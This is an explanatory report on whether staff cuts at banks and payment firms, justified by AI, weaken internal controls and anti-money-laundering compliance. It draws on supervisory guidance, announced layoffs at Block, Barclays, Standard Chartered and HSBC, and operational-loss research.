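# Whether AI-justified staff cuts in finance weaken internal controls and compliance

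## How financial firms check their own work

Internal controls are the checks, approvals, records and reviews a firm uses to prevent or catch errors, fraud and rule-breaking. Banks, payment companies and other regulated financial firms have far more of them than most businesses, because they handle other people's money and must by law watch for crime among their customers. Control staff, whose main job is to run and test these controls, work in operations, risk, compliance and audit departments.

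During 2025 and 2026, a number of financial firms cut staff, often in those same departments, citing AI that they already used or expected to use. These cuts could weaken controls if the software does the work worse than the people did, or strengthen them if it does the work better. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know what the staff did, and the easiest way to see that is to follow one payment and one new customer.

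### A payment

If a furniture importer asks its US bank to wire $250,000 to a supplier, the bank will probably send the money over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for large payments. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guide for bank examiners, describes settlement over Fedwire as immediate, final and irrevocable. If the bank notices a mistake the next morning, it has to ask the recipient for the money back, so it needs to do most of its checking before it sends the payment.

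When an importer asks its bank to wire money, some of the bank's controls are already in place. An administrator who cannot send money has decided which employees may use the wire system and up to what amount. A clerk confirms that the request really came from the importer, often by phoning back, and enters the payment. A different employee approves it. The system can refuse an amount above the clerk's ceiling, an entry outside set hours or a payment to a country the bank has barred. Once the money has gone, someone reconciles the payment by comparing the bank's own entry with a record from a separate system to check that they match. Monitoring software compares the wire with the importer's usual business and flags it for a person to review if it stands out. Months later, an internal auditor may draw a sample of wires and test whether all these steps took place.

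FDIC examiners also check the list of people with access to the wire system for anyone who no longer works at the bank. This is usually a minor item, but it grows in a layoff because the bank must remove each departing employee's access and reassign their approval duties with fewer staff.

Financial firms' internal checks rest on separation of duties, commonly called the four-eyes principle, which means that no one person controls a transaction from beginning to end. A clerk who could both enter and approve a wire could pay a friend, and if the same clerk also reconciled the accounts, nobody might notice for years. The Basel Committee, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree international standards, has supervisors check that each bank separates the work of committing the bank to a deal, paying out its money and keeping its accounts. The committee's *Operational risk* (2026)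 also lists a holiday policy that keeps employees away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. This can expose hidden losses, because someone hiding a loss usually has to be at work to keep it hidden.

Separating duties takes more employees. When a bank has too few to do it, the FDIC tells examiners to look for a substitute, such as two approvals on each wire transfer.

### A new account

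When someone asks to open an account at a branch, an employee collects their name, date of birth, address and identity number. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who controls it, according to *FFIEC BSA/AML Examination Manual Explained*, a guide by the compliance software seller Sanction Scanner. The bank uses this information to build a risk profile that describes the customer and the activity to expect. Customers who look riskier get a closer review, and at many banks a compliance officer must approve the account before it opens. Operations staff check that the file is complete and matches the account record. Analysts then monitor how the customer uses the account, and auditors later sample the files.

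A bank cannot rely on branch employees as its only check, because some may be complicit. In the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, part of TD Bank's US plea agreement, the bank admitted that five branch employees had helped a money-laundering network, often for a fee. They opened accounts, handed over dozens of cash cards and removed internal blocks, including freezes on some account activity. The network moved about $39 million to Colombia through these accounts. The bank did not identify the insiders' role until the police arrested one of them in October 2023.

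### The three lines of defence

Banks usually divide control work into three lines of defence, a scheme that the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) sets out for banks of every size. The first line is the business itself, which takes the risks and has to manage them. It includes branch employees, wire clerks, approvers and most of the operations staff who reconcile accounts. The second line is risk management and compliance, which work independently of the business, monitor its risks across the whole firm, write policies and test whether people follow them. The third line is internal audit, which reviews the work of the other two on behalf of the board of directors. Auditors may not build or run the controls they examine.

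Much of what risk and compliance staff do is called challenge. A trading desk or lending team assesses its own risks and tends to find them acceptable, so someone from risk management questions the assessment and, if necessary, holds up the decision. The Basel Committee expects banks to keep evidence of this challenge and to give each line of defence enough budget, tools and staff. Many countries have similar legal requirements on resources.

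The lines of defense overlap on purpose. If the approver misses a bad wire transfer, the reconciler may find it, and if both miss it, the auditor may. This overlap makes the effects of staff cuts hard to study, because a firm can run one line short-staffed for a long time without a loss if another line still catches the errors. Losses appear when two or three checks fail on the same transaction.

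### Operational risk and its seven kinds of loss

When these checks fail, the result is usually an operational loss. The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the chance that a bank loses money because its own procedures, staff or technology fall short or break down, or because of something that happens outside the bank. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A transfer to the wrong account is an operational loss, while a loan that goes bad because the borrower's shop failed is a credit loss.

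The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the rule banks use to calculate how much capital to hold against operational risk, sorts losses into seven types. The European Banking Authority kept all seven when it revised its own categories in 2025, according to *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025), a notice from ORX, an association through which banks share loss data.

| Type of loss | What it covers | Examples |
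|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves an insider | Hidden trades, embezzlement, bribes |
| External fraud | Fraud or theft by outsiders | Forgery, robbery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, safety or discrimination law | Disputes over dismissal, injury claims |
| Clients, products and business practices | Failures of duty to clients, improper business practices, badly designed products | Unsuitable advice, market manipulation, money laundering |
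| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and similar events | Storms, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of technology or utilities | Software faults, power cuts |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Errors in processing, and disputes with trading partners and suppliers | Wrong data entry, missed deadlines, failure to file a required report |

The types classify losses by what happened, not by why. If an exhausted clerk with twice the old workload types an extra zero, the bank records a data-entry error under process management, because there is no type for understaffing. Banks must also collect some description of each loss's causes, but the detail varies with the size of the loss. Layoffs can also cause operational losses directly, through disputes over dismissal, and those losses don't show whether the checks have weakened.

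Money laundering failures are harder to detect from a bank's losses. Criminals who launder money through a bank do not normally steal from it, and the bank may earn fees on their accounts. The bank loses money only if the authorities find out and fine it, so until then a serious failure may not appear in its loss records.

### From transaction to suspicious activity report

Many of the cases that bear on staffing concern anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the legal duty to detect and report suspicious money flows. US banks do this mainly through two reports to the Treasury, as the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) explains. One is a routine report on any cash transaction above $10,000. The other, the suspicious activity report, takes judgement, and a bank reaches it through a chain of steps:

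1. Software runs transactions through a set of rules. One rule might pick out an account that receives many cash deposits in several cities and sends the money abroad the same day.
2. If a transaction fits a rule, the system produces an alert. Employees can also refer a customer who worries them, and police inquiries can start a review.
3. An analyst reviews the alert against what the bank knows of the customer. A large deposit may turn out to be an inheritance or the sale of a house, and the analyst closes the alert.
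4. If no innocent explanation fits, an investigator looks further, through account histories and outside sources, and recommends whether to report.
5. A senior person or a committee makes the decision, and the bank files a report with a written account of what looked wrong.

The investigator does not have to prove a crime, which is the job of the police. For most suspicious transactions, the reporting threshold is $5,000. If the activity continues, the bank can review another 90 days of it and then has 30 more days to file another report.

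*Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), gives banks 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The deadline runs from when the bank, having looked into the matter, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is suspicious, not from the alert. The council asks only that banks complete the review itself within a "reasonable period of time". So if a compliance department loses half its analysts, alerts can pile up unread while every report the bank does file goes out on time, and an outsider who looked only at filing deadlines would not notice the problem.

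A staff shortage can also be hidden by the cut-offs a bank sets in the rules that produce the alerts. The FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose filter catches only daily cash transactions above $10,000. People who want to avoid the cash report deposit slightly less, so the filter misses the customers it should find. Banks discover such gaps through threshold testing, in which staff check whether the cut-offs let suspicious activity through without an alert. A department with too few analysts has a motive to leave the gap alone, or to raise the cut-offs until its analysts can handle the number of alerts. The FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not tailor alert volumes solely to existing staffing levels.

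Banks also do not always keep a record when they decide against filing a report. The council's manual still advises them to document such decisions, but the NCUA, which supervises US credit unions, and the other agencies have since stated in answers to common questions that no rule requires it (NCUA, 2025). Without a record, auditors and supervisors cannot easily tell a careful decision from a hurried one.

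### What a staff cut could change

Staff cuts can damage these arrangements in several ways. Fewer people handle the same number of alerts and reconciliations, so they skip steps or fall behind. Firms also lose expertise, because the longest-serving employees often know which anomalies matter. Curti, Fauver and Mihov (2023), in *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk*, found that large US banks with better policies towards their employees had lower operational losses, and that training and development accounted for most of the link. Their study concerns training, not layoffs, but it fits the idea that skill prevents losses. Duties may merge, so that one employee both enters and approves the same transaction. A risk manager may challenge traders less when covering four desks instead of one, or when afraid of being laid off next. System maintenance, such as threshold testing, is easy to postpone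 because skipping it has no immediate visible effect.

AI could improve on the staff it replaces. It can check every transaction where people could only check a sample, review an alert within minutes, and apply the same standard to the last case of the day as to the first. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, warned in an older handbook, *Internal Control*, that even well-trained people can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused". The Basel Committee accepts that automated processes make fewer errors than manual ones, but adds that they bring risks of their own. One risk is weaker separation of duties. If the same AI model prepares a payment and then checks it, the process still has two steps, but a single blind spot can defeat both. The committee describes dual control as the work of two or more separate entities, "usually persons",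 which leaves open how different two pieces of software have to be to count as separate.

It is hard to prove whether these cuts weaken controls, because they are recent and firms often discover operational losses long after the events that caused them. Later data will also be hard to interpret, because control staff find the errors and record the losses. A firm that dismisses some of them may record fewer problems because fewer people are looking. Conversely, a better AI system might make a firm look worse for a while by finding old failures that everyone had missed.

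The evidence on whether AI-justified staff cuts weaken controls is still indirect. Loss records are detailed but mostly predate the current wave of AI. Staffing studies compare banks that differ in many ways besides headcount. Enforcement cases and investigations of large losses give the closest view of how thinly staffed control departments fail, but they begin only after something has gone wrong, so they leave out lean departments that work well. Researchers can measure how accurately AI performs control tasks, but they seldom do so in a working bank after the staff have left.

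## Which jobs finance firms are cutting and how far AI is the reason

Many of the jobs that financial firms said they would cut in 2025 and 2026 still exist. News reports often add together layoffs already made, targets for 2030 and plans that banks are still studying, but only the layoffs already made can have weakened controls so far.

### Cuts made and cuts planned

Block, the US payments company behind Square and Cash App, made the deepest cut. On 26 February 2026 it announced it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the decision to AI. According to *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), the company considered several smaller cuts but chose a single large one, partly to protect morale. Amrita Ahuja, who runs finance and operations at Block, acknowledged that the remaining employees would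 have more work in the near term.

In October 2026 the British bank Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs during the year, or 5% of its staff. Its finance chief, Anna Cross, told reporters that 1,000 had already gone and the rest would go by the end of December (Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive*, 2026). In early December, Butcher's *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* described the remaining 4,000 cuts as under way. NatWest, a smaller British bank, reported 1,400 fewer employees since January, but about a quarter of that drop came from the sale of a consultancy business and was unrelated to AI (Norman, *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*, 2026).

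Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, said in May 2026 that it would remove more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030. *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* (Li, 2026) compares this with the roughly 51,000 people the bank employed in support services in mid-2025. Other reports put the cut at nearly 8,000 roles. The bank expects growth elsewhere to offset part of the cut. Its spokesperson said it would retrain staff where it could, "but not everyone will be" retrained (*Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate functions roles*, Human Resources Online).

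Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* reports that HSBC is looking into cutting 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices. HSBC's disclosures show only 5,143 fewer staff worldwide over the 18 months to June 2026, about half of them in the first half of 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026). Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, says it plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs as it moves tasks to AI, subject to negotiation with unions.

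Citigroup is finishing the largest job-cutting programme at a US bank, which is due to remove 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026. It announced the cuts in January 2024 as part of a reorganisation, before AI became the usual explanation. Bank of America and Wells Fargo have both said that their total staff would fall in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (凤凰网, 2026). Marianne Lake, then head of consumer banking at JPMorgan Chase, told investors in May 2025 that the operations team was "at the tip of the spear" in using new AI tools (quoted in Toulon, 2026, *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient*). Lake expected operations staff to fall by about 10% over five years.

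A bank can reach a target like that without layoffs by not replacing people who resign or retire. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reported in July that US banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. A freeze is easier on employees than layoffs, but it could weaken controls more because managers don't choose which posts become empty. The analysts who can most easily find another job may be the ones a compliance department most needs. Freezes also attract little publicity, so the announced figures probably understate how much control departments have shrunk.

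### Which cuts reach control staff

Firms seldom say how many of the jobs they are cutting belong to people who run or test controls, but the functions they name give a rough idea.

| Firm | Jobs named | Are control staff among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | Corporate functions, including human resources, risk and compliance | Yes, in the second line |
| JPMorgan Chase | Operations | Yes, mostly in the first line |
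| HSBC | Middle and back offices (under study) | Very probably |
| Citigroup | Middle and back offices, among others | Very probably |
| Barclays | Support functions, including developers | Unclear |
| Nordea | Work that AI can take over | Unclear |
| Block | All parts of the company | The company says it kept its compliance and risk capabilities |

Of the bank offices listed in the table, the back office processes transactions and keeps the records, and the middle office measures risk and checks trades before they reach the back office. A bank that shrinks these offices is cutting some of the people who approve payments and reconcile accounts, even if it doesn't mention compliance when it announces the cuts.

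Standard Chartered comes closest to saying outright that it will cut control staff. Both The Next Web's *Standard Chartered will cut 7,800 back-office jobs to ‘the machines’ by 2030* (2026) and HCAMag's *Standard Chartered axes nearly 8,000 jobs in sweeping AI overhaul* list risk and compliance among the functions due to shrink. The cuts will most affect the back-office centres in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw, according to 凤凰网.

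The bank's targets also suggest that its total staff will hardly fall. It wants income to grow by 5% to 7% a year from 2025 to 2028, or 16% to 23% in total, and income per employee to rise by about 20% by 2028. If both targets start from 2025, the bank would end up with between 4% fewer and 2% more employees. It would therefore be moving people from support work to client-facing work. A smaller group of risk and compliance staff would then be checking a larger business, which would test the AI more than cutting the business and its control staff together.

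It is less clear which jobs Barclays is cutting. About 60% of the cuts fall on support functions, and reports differ on what that means. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) suggests that these are developers. Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, quotes Cross as saying "including fewer developers", which leaves room for operations or compliance staff. Developers are not control staff, but banks rely on them to maintain the software that produces alerts and blocks payments.

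According to Cameron, Bloomberg's sources said HSBC also planned to cut about half the management and specialist jobs in its UK wealth business, and 70% of its financial advisers, while using AI to serve affluent clients. Few of these people are control staff, but managers in a wealth business are usually the first to notice unsuitable advice, which is one of the standard types of operational loss.

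Nordea and Block have both given public assurances about their controls. A Nordea spokesperson told Insurance Journal that the bank keeps a strong focus on compliance and on "appropriate human oversight in critical processes" as it brings in AI. Block's Ahuja told Estrada that there was no company-wide percentage target for cuts, and that leaders planned their own teams around three principles: maintaining "compliance and risk capabilities" across its payment, savings and commerce businesses, keeping its platforms resilient and trustworthy, and preserving its ability to build new products. Block made maintaining these compliance and risk capabilities a condition before it chose who would go, which matters especially because US state regulators had fined the company in 2025 over its anti-money-laundering programme.

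Block's statement is also vague. A "capability" could mean the same number of investigators, or a third as many with better software, and Ahuja gave no figures for compliance staff before and after the cut. Ahuja's examples were mostly about building things faster. Engineers were each getting 40% more done with AI tools, and a risk underwriting model that used to take a quarter had taken a fraction of that time. Neither example shows that fewer people can review alerts as well as before. Ahuja listed sales and AI engineering as the areas where Block expected to keep hiring.

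### Is AI the real reason?

Job cuts may weaken controls more when a firm falsely attributes them to AI than when AI has actually taken over the work. If a bank lays off analysts because software now reviews alerts, the effect on controls depends mainly on how good the software is. If the bank simply wanted lower costs, fewer people have to do the same work without that software. An exception would be an overstaffed firm that could lose some people without harm.

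That exception is central to the dispute over Block. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described suspicions that companies present ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said that the company had corrected this in 2024 and that over-hiring alone did not explain the layoffs.

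Ahuja's answer to the sceptics was "Look at the data". Block's gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there for years while the company grew. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The 2026 figure is weak evidence of AI's effect. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% that year, which with unchanged staff would lift the figure to about $1.2 million. Most of the remaining rise comes from dividing by far fewer people, and would appear whether or not AI was doing any of their work. The earlier rise is better evidence because it came before the cut, but a company trimming an over-large staff would show a similar rise.

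Norman reported that Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". But in the longer quotation that Bot Mutiny took from the Guardian, he credited the bulk of the gains to investment in technology and simpler processes, then added that AI "has an important role to play". The longer version is probably more accurate, since it fits his other remarks, including a description of AI as the icing on the cake. The Guardian did not report how many of the 5,000 job cuts were due to AI. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be wrong to attribute them all to AI, because Barclays is also running a broad cost-cutting programme. The trade union Unite called AI an "excuse".

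Barclays also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to AI. From January 2027, British law removes the cap of about £124,000 on compensation for unfair dismissal. Six lawyers told Reuters that job cuts in financial services had risen sharply before the change, as Butcher noted. The legal change explains the timing of the cuts better than their number, but a bank rushing to finish by Christmas has less time to test whether software can do the work of the people leaving.

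HSBC's finance chief, Pam Kaur, did not mention AI when she explained $1.9 billion of cost savings in October 2026. She credited a reorganisation begun in early 2025, fewer overlapping posts, changes among senior managers, and simpler products and processes, according to Now財經's *滙控CFO郭珮瑛：即將完成20億美元削成本計劃*. HSBC's fall in headcount so far therefore looks mostly like ordinary restructuring, while the 20,000 job cuts under study depend on AI that is still unproven there.

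Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, said in May that its plan to cut jobs was "not cost-cutting" and that the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment. He later said the remarks had been taken out of context (Morningstar, *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"*), and Hong Kong's banking regulator asked the bank whether it was using AI as a pretext for layoffs. The financial targets published with the plan include reducing costs from 63% of income in 2025 to about 57% in 2028. This target gives managers a reason to keep cutting jobs even if the software disappoints. The AI explanation could still be true, because a bank can want lower costs and also have software that makes them possible.

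In November Winters defended the plan by saying that Standard Chartered still had about 100,000 employees, as it had when Winters took over 11 years earlier, because it had filled other posts while automation removed some 25,000. Other reports put its staff at 80,000 to 82,000, possibly because they count different groups of workers. Most of those 11 years also came before banks used generative AI. If Winters's account is right, a bank can automate a great deal of work without shrinking. This time, however, the bank has announced a cut to particular functions before the AI has done the work.

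Figures for the whole economy do not establish how many job cuts AI has caused. The US outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI in 21% of the job cuts announced up to September 2026, more than any other reason. But the count relies on employers' stated reasons, which may be excuses. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Insurance Journal around the time of Standard Chartered's announcement that productivity statistics did not show the boom one would expect if AI were replacing large numbers of people. However, a few banks could save a great deal of labour without noticeably changing national statistics. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain, who works with financial firms, made the more telling point in the same article that AI was still experimental at most of them and in use only in "very narrow areas".

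Banks have since gone further, and the hiring freezes and the loss of developer jobs at Barclays suggest that AI is replacing some work. But the savings may not last. Butcher relayed a Financial Times report that the cost of upgrading security systems was cancelling out banks' savings from AI, and a Sky report that HSBC had ordered all its technology staff to focus on resisting cyberattacks. A bank in that position could need more control staff in one department while cutting them in another.

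Kristin Milchanowski, the chief AI and data officer at the Canadian bank BMO, called AI-related layoffs "lazy" (Crosman, 2026, *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*). Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation argued that Europe's labour shortages, ageing population and strong unions would push its banks to retrain staff. Morgan Stanley, however, has forecast that more than 200,000 European banking jobs could be at risk over five years.

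### Reversals

Two firms have publicly gone back on replacing customer service staff with AI. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the redundancies, apologised, and said its assessment had not adequately covered all the relevant business considerations.

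Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, had stopped most hiring and let its staff shrink as people left. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again, though it kept the AI assistant.

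Both mistakes came to light quickly because they affected customers directly. Callers who wait 40 minutes complain, and managers can see from the long queue that the bot can't handle the calls. When a bank has too few people reviewing alerts, nobody outside the bank is kept waiting, and the customers whose transactions go unreviewed may be the least likely to complain.

By early December 2026, no firm or regulator had publicly traced a control failure to an AI-justified cut. Among the large cuts, Block's had been in place for nine months, Barclays was still making most of its cuts, and Standard Chartered had until 2030 to complete its plan. Supervisors often take years to investigate a compliance failure and publish their findings, so the lack of findings so far is weak evidence that the cuts have been safe.

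## What loss records and staffing studies show

Banks keep detailed records of their operational losses, but it is too early to tell from them whether the banks that cut staff in 2025 and 2026 went on to lose more. Older records show how long a loss usually stays hidden, and researchers have used them to work out what kind of workforce tends to have fewer losses.

### What the databases hold

The Federal Reserve runs the main operational-loss database in the United States. Large bank holding companies, which own US banks, must report the amount, dates, type and a description of each operational loss above their own collection threshold. The Federal Reserve uses these records in stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. *Haste Makes Waste* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2020) counted 376,443 losses of $20,000 or more at 38 of these companies between 2001 and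 2018.

Since 2018, the reporting rule has exempted groups with less than $100 billion in assets. It also does not cover payments companies such as Block. Federal Reserve staff and the banks' own internal auditors examine the quality of the data, so a bank that cuts its audit staff has fewer people checking its loss records.

ORX, the association through which banks share loss data, has a wider international collection. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 700,000 losses from 2002 to 2017 at 74 large banks on several continents in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. Members report voluntarily and anonymously. A researcher can see that a large bank in Western Europe lost €300,000 on a processing error, but cannot identify the bank to check whether it had just laid off the people who reconcile its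 accounts.

Commercial vendors also compile losses from press reports and other public sources. These collections name the banks but are tiny by comparison. Frame and colleagues mention one with 2,426 losses and another with about 7,300. Conlon, Huan and Ongena (2020), in *Operational Risk Capital*, used one such collection to study what happened after European banks had to start holding capital against operational risk in 2007, when only a few large US banks had to do the same. Losses at the European banks fell by up to 90% relative to similar US banks, but only at banks whose chosen method of calculating the capital required them to demonstrate strong risk management. Banks that were already short of capital saw no improvement, and the economists suspect that these banks had underinvested, for example by putting off updates to core systems. This suggests that cutting the budget for controls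 leads to larger losses later, although the study did not measure spending on controls directly.

None of the fields that these researchers describe covers how many people worked in the department, how many had left in the past year or how many cases each handled. The written descriptions in the Federal Reserve's data might occasionally mention a staff shortage, but a bank has little reason to volunteer one to its supervisor. To connect losses with staff cuts, a researcher has to find headcounts elsewhere and match them to named banks, which the ORX data do not allow.

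Many failures never enter the records. ORX includes an event only if it cost the bank at least €20,000 and the loss appeared in its accounts. Economists who use the Federal Reserve's data drop losses under $20,000 because the banks differ in the smallest loss they record. The data therefore leave out the many small mistakes a tired clerk makes, near misses, and alert backlogs that have not yet led to a fine.

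### How long losses stay hidden

For each loss, ORX records the dates when the event happened, when staff became aware of it and when the bank entered it in its accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues found that banks took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 days to book it, a total of 435 days, or a little over 14 months.

The delay varies widely by type of loss. The table applies the average delay for each type to a loss that happened on 1 June 2026, about three months after Block announced its cut.

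| Type of loss | Days to discovery | Further days to booking | Bank discovers it | Bank books it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| Processing errors | 254 | 143 | February 2027 | July 2027 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 | December 2027 | September 2028 |
| All types | 251 | 184 | February 2027 | August 2027 |

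Internal fraud takes longer to find than most losses because the culprit hides it. At any given moment, an undiscovered external fraud was about 40% more likely to be found than an undiscovered internal one. Improper business practices, such as selling clients unsuitable products, take the longest to find. These cases often end up in court, and a bank may not know the cost until it settles them.

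If staff cuts had weakened controls at a bank by mid-2026, its accounts would contain little sign of it by early December. External fraud losses would appear first. The average processing error or internal fraud would surface in 2027.

The effect of Barclays' cuts will take longer to judge. Western European banks took an average of 403 days to discover a loss and another 110 to book it. North American banks took 146 days to discover one. At the Western European pace, a loss on the last day of 2026, when Barclays expects to have finished this year's cuts, would be discovered in February 2028 and booked that May.

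These dates are probably too early. The averages include only losses that banks had found by the time the data ended, so they leave out the slowest cases. Curti and colleagues put the usual lag for large losses at several years. The averages also describe banks in ordinary times, not banks that had just dismissed some of the people who find losses. Small banks took longer than large ones to discover losses, and Aldasoro and colleagues suggest this may be because small banks have fewer people managing risk. If so, a large bank that cuts its risk staff may become slower too.

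Delays of this kind hid a great deal of damage before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had sold bad mortgage securities and engaged in other improper practices during the boom years. Losses peaked in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by the date banks booked them. The banks' 2006 accounts would have made their controls look sound.

The crisis also shows why it will be hard to attribute losses to staff cuts, even once the losses of 2026 appear. Operational losses rise and fall with the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues found that they tend to increase after a credit boom and after a period of very low interest rates, as bankers take more risks in good times. If losses climb in 2028, staff cuts will be only one possible explanation. Comparing banks that cut control staff with banks that did not, over the same years, will help isolate the effect of the cuts.

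Outside researchers may have to wait even longer. Curti and colleagues used loss data that ended in 2017, and their study appeared in November 2023. At that pace, a similar study of losses through 2027 would appear around 2033. The Federal Reserve, which receives the reports every quarter, could examine the losses much sooner.

### Why a few quiet years prove little

Even with complete and up-to-date records, a bank would struggle to judge its controls by its losses, because a small share of events accounts for most of the money lost. *A few rotten apples* (Anand, Kushwaha and Jayadev, 2024) uses the internal records of a large state-owned Indian bank for 2007 to 2020. Of the bank's 3,341 operational losses, the ten largest made up 37% of the total amount and the hundred largest 81%. About 6% of the events accounted for roughly 95% of the total.

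Suppose that the ten largest losses fell at random over the 13 years or so of data. On average, a two-year period would contain one or two of them, and about one such period in five would contain none. An executive who cut control staff at the start of a period with none could point to two years without a loss of that size. If the cuts doubled the rate of such losses, the bank would expect about three in two years. But even without cuts, chance alone would produce three or more in about a fifth of two-year periods, so the bank could not tell from its own losses whether the cuts had raised the rate.

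The Indian bank is an unusual case. Most of its losses were external frauds tied to bad loans, in which a borrower had diverted the money or sold the collateral without telling the bank. In a country where lenders could seize collateral more easily, many of these would have remained ordinary credit losses. But losses in the United States are also concentrated in a few large events. In the data that Curti and colleagues used, operational losses averaged $194 million per bank per quarter, while the median was $14 million. The largest 1% of events, relative to bank size, accounted for about 85% of the money lost.

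Large American banks have more losses than the Indian bank, and the number of losses is steadier than their cost, so a supervisor would get a better early warning from counting small losses. In the US data, processing errors made up 35% of events but less than 15% of the money lost, and external fraud made up 38% of events and 4% of the money. Both are common enough for a bank to notice a change within a year or two. Improper business practices made up only 13% of events but 77% of the money, and banks take longest to discover them. A bank's error counts could therefore hold steady for two years while more expensive failures went undiscovered.

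### Workforce policies at 26 US banks

Curti and colleagues linked better workforce policies to lower losses by combining the Federal Reserve's loss records with a score for how each bank treated its employees. The study covered 336,443 losses between 2002 and 2017 at 26 groups that together held about 74% of US banking assets.

The score came from Refinitiv, a financial data company, and combined 16 indicators of health and safety, diversity, training, and flexible working. Most are yes-or-no questions about what the bank has in place or claims to do, such as whether it has a policy to support skills training or claims to offer flexible hours. The researchers tested whether a bank had lower losses in periods when its score was higher, allowing for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter and for changes in the bank's size, profitability, pay, and governance.

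When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores typically vary), its quarterly losses were 6.6% lower. Curti and colleagues also express the difference in dollars, as $173,730 less in losses per quarter for each $1 billion of assets, or $28 million for the median bank. That is about two-thirds of the average loss, which was about $257,000 per $1 billion of assets. The dollar figure probably reflects a few enormous losses, which count for much less in the calculation behind the 6.6%, so the 6.6% is safer to quote.

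Better policies went with fewer losses, both small and large. Each standard deviation increase in policy quality went with 7% to 8% fewer very large losses. A very large loss can threaten a bank's survival, though it can plan for a steady stream of small errors.

The link held for internal fraud, for disputes over employment and safety, and, less certainly, for improper business practices. As the researchers had expected, they found no link for external fraud, storm damage or system failures. They also found none for processing errors, where they had expected one. This makes the study harder to use as evidence about operations staff, because wrong entries and missed deadlines are what one would expect from badly trained or overstretched clerks, and are the losses most likely to follow back-office cuts.

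One possible reason is that banks already prevent or catch most processing errors through separation of duties and reconciliation, whatever the quality of their training. Training might matter more for conduct, where an employee has to recognise that a sale is improper or a colleague is behaving strangely. The study cannot confirm this explanation. Alternatively, the score may be too crude to pick up the kind of training a payments clerk needs.

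When the researchers analyzed all four areas together, only training still had a clear link with lower losses. But banks with good training scores usually also had good health and safety scores and good flexibility scores, with correlations above 0.7, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The training score also included two items that don't teach analysts to read alerts, namely whether a bank claimed to promote from within and whether it trained its suppliers on environmental and social issues.

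#### Did the policies cause the lower losses?

A well-run bank might have both good training and low losses without one causing the other. Curti and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways.

They first used an instrument, something that pushes banks towards better workforce policies but has no other effect on their losses. They chose an index of gender equality, published in 2002, for the state where a bank has its headquarters. Banks in more equal states had better policies, and the policies that the index predicted were associated with lower losses. The result held when they used the index of neighbouring states instead.

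The method depends on the unprovable assumption that gender equality in a state affects a bank's losses only through the bank's workforce policies. The index does not change over time, so the researchers had to compare different banks instead of following each one, and seven of the 26 have their headquarters in New York. Banks in more equal states may also differ in their business, their regulators or their exposure to lawsuits. Using the neighbouring states' index removes some of these worries, but not those about regional differences.

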